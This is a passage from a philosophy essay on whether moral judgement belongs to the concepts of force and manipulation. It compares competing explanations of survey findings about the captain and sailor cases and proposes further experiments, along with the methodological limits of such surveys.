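The factual features don't explain why the captain seems less forced when he drowns his wife. One possibility is that moral judgement is part of the concept of force. Knobe argues more generally in *Person as scientist, person as moralist* that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand one another, rather than only interfering with those abilities from outside. On this view, someone who ignored morality altogether would be using a different concept, not applying "forced" more accurately. This resembles the view that "manipulation" is a thick concept, although here the judgement is about the options the person turned down.

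The concept may instead be neutral, while morality affects which alternatives people consider. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* applies this idea to judgements about freedom, causes and intentions. For example, a woman who says there is nothing to eat in the house isn't counting the cat food. The word "nothing" is neutral, but her values help determine what she counts. "He had no choice" may work the same way, by leaving out options that aren't worth considering.

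Young and Phillips favour explaining the effect as a bias, in which people want to blame someone and adjust their view of the facts to suit. They argue that if morality were properly part of the concept, people wouldn't be mistaken in saying that the captain forced the sailor more than the sailor was forced.

The explanations lead to different predictions about experiments with the captain.

| Experiment | Morality is part of the concept | Morality affects the alternatives people consider | Bias |
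|---|---|---|---|
| The same people say how far he forced the sailor and how far the sailor was forced | The answers match | The answers may differ, but less if people think about both men's options | The answers differ, and people correct them when they notice |
| People must list every possible option, however foolish, before answering | The difference between cargo and wife stays | The difference shrinks | The difference stays if they still blame him |
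| People have no wish to blame the captain, though they think the act wrong | The difference stays | The difference stays | The difference shrinks |

The results so far don't clearly favour one explanation. Of 83 people, 43 gave matching answers, which fits the bias explanation but also the idea that the second question reminded them of the other man's options. Young and Phillips say that thinking about what someone could have done instead may be how moral judgement affects judgements of force, so the two explanations can be combined. I think the explanation by alternatives has a slight advantage because it accounts for both the case of the captain's wife and the effect of telling the story about the sailor. The view that morality is part of the concept doesn't by itself explain why the same act looks more or less forced depending on whom the question mentions.

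Which explanation is right matters for defining force. If morality only affects which alternatives people consider, we can define force in neutral words, but anyone applying the definition still has to decide which options count. Robert Nozick's account of threats had the same gap, and people filled it with a moral baseline. If the effect is a bias, a value-free definition could be correct even though most people's answers don't fit it. But we can't tell from an inconsistency alone which answer to correct. Even when people gave matching answers, those answers may already have been too low because they condemned the sailor. To find out, an experimenter would have to check whether the same people also gave matching answers about the cargo, and whether those were higher.

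### What a survey can say about a definition

A more direct experiment would use the word "manipulate" in its questions about the interrogator who flatters his prisoner and lies to her. Half the participants would read that he wants to find a bomb, and half that he wants gossip. All of them would say whether he manipulated her and, separately, whether he did anything wrong. If nearly everyone says that he manipulated her in both versions but did nothing wrong in the bomb version, it will be hard to maintain that wrongness is part of what they mean by the word. If many people don't call it manipulation in the bomb version, defenders of a neutral definition will have to explain why. They could say that those people avoid the word because it sounds like a criticism. An experimenter could test this by letting participants answer "yes, but he was right to".

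The question would need careful wording. If the findings about force carry over to manipulation, people might answer "did the leader manipulate her?" and "was she manipulated?" differently when asked about a sect member who has done something terrible, because those who want to blame her will be reluctant to give her an excuse. Young and Phillips expect jurors to judge duress differently depending on which defendant is on trial.

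Philosophers have good reason not to rely only on their own reactions to such questions. Sripada points to a large body of psychological research showing that people are poor at identifying which feature of a situation produced their response. A philosopher may be right that the guilt-tripping daughter manipulates her father but wrong about which feature of the case led him to think so. Changing one feature at a time is a better way to identify it.

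Jongepier and Klenk think experiments are useful for collecting intuitions from a wider range of people, but doubt that laypeople's answers can tell us much about the nature or value of manipulation, especially if it turns out to be a technical concept that takes some expertise to grasp. That doubt seems reasonable for a definition meant for engineers or lawyers, but weaker for one meant to fit ordinary intuitions, as Shlomo Cohen wants his to do. A survey could test whether most people agree with him that a calculated smile is manipulation.

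The experiments described here also sampled too narrow a group to settle what "ordinary" people think. Their participants came from a mall in North Carolina and from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Phillips and Shaw, and Murray and Lombrozo, used only people in the United States. These results therefore can't test Byrnes's suggestion that some of our intuitions about free will are peculiar to Western culture.

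Even a perfect survey of how people use a word wouldn't settle what the word means, because other things can affect how they use it. If tired walkers overestimate the distance to an inn, it doesn't follow that "far" means "tiring". We can correct the walkers with a map because we can measure distance independently of how they feel. To check judgements about "forced" and "manipulated" in the same way, we would need the value-free definition that philosophers are still arguing about.
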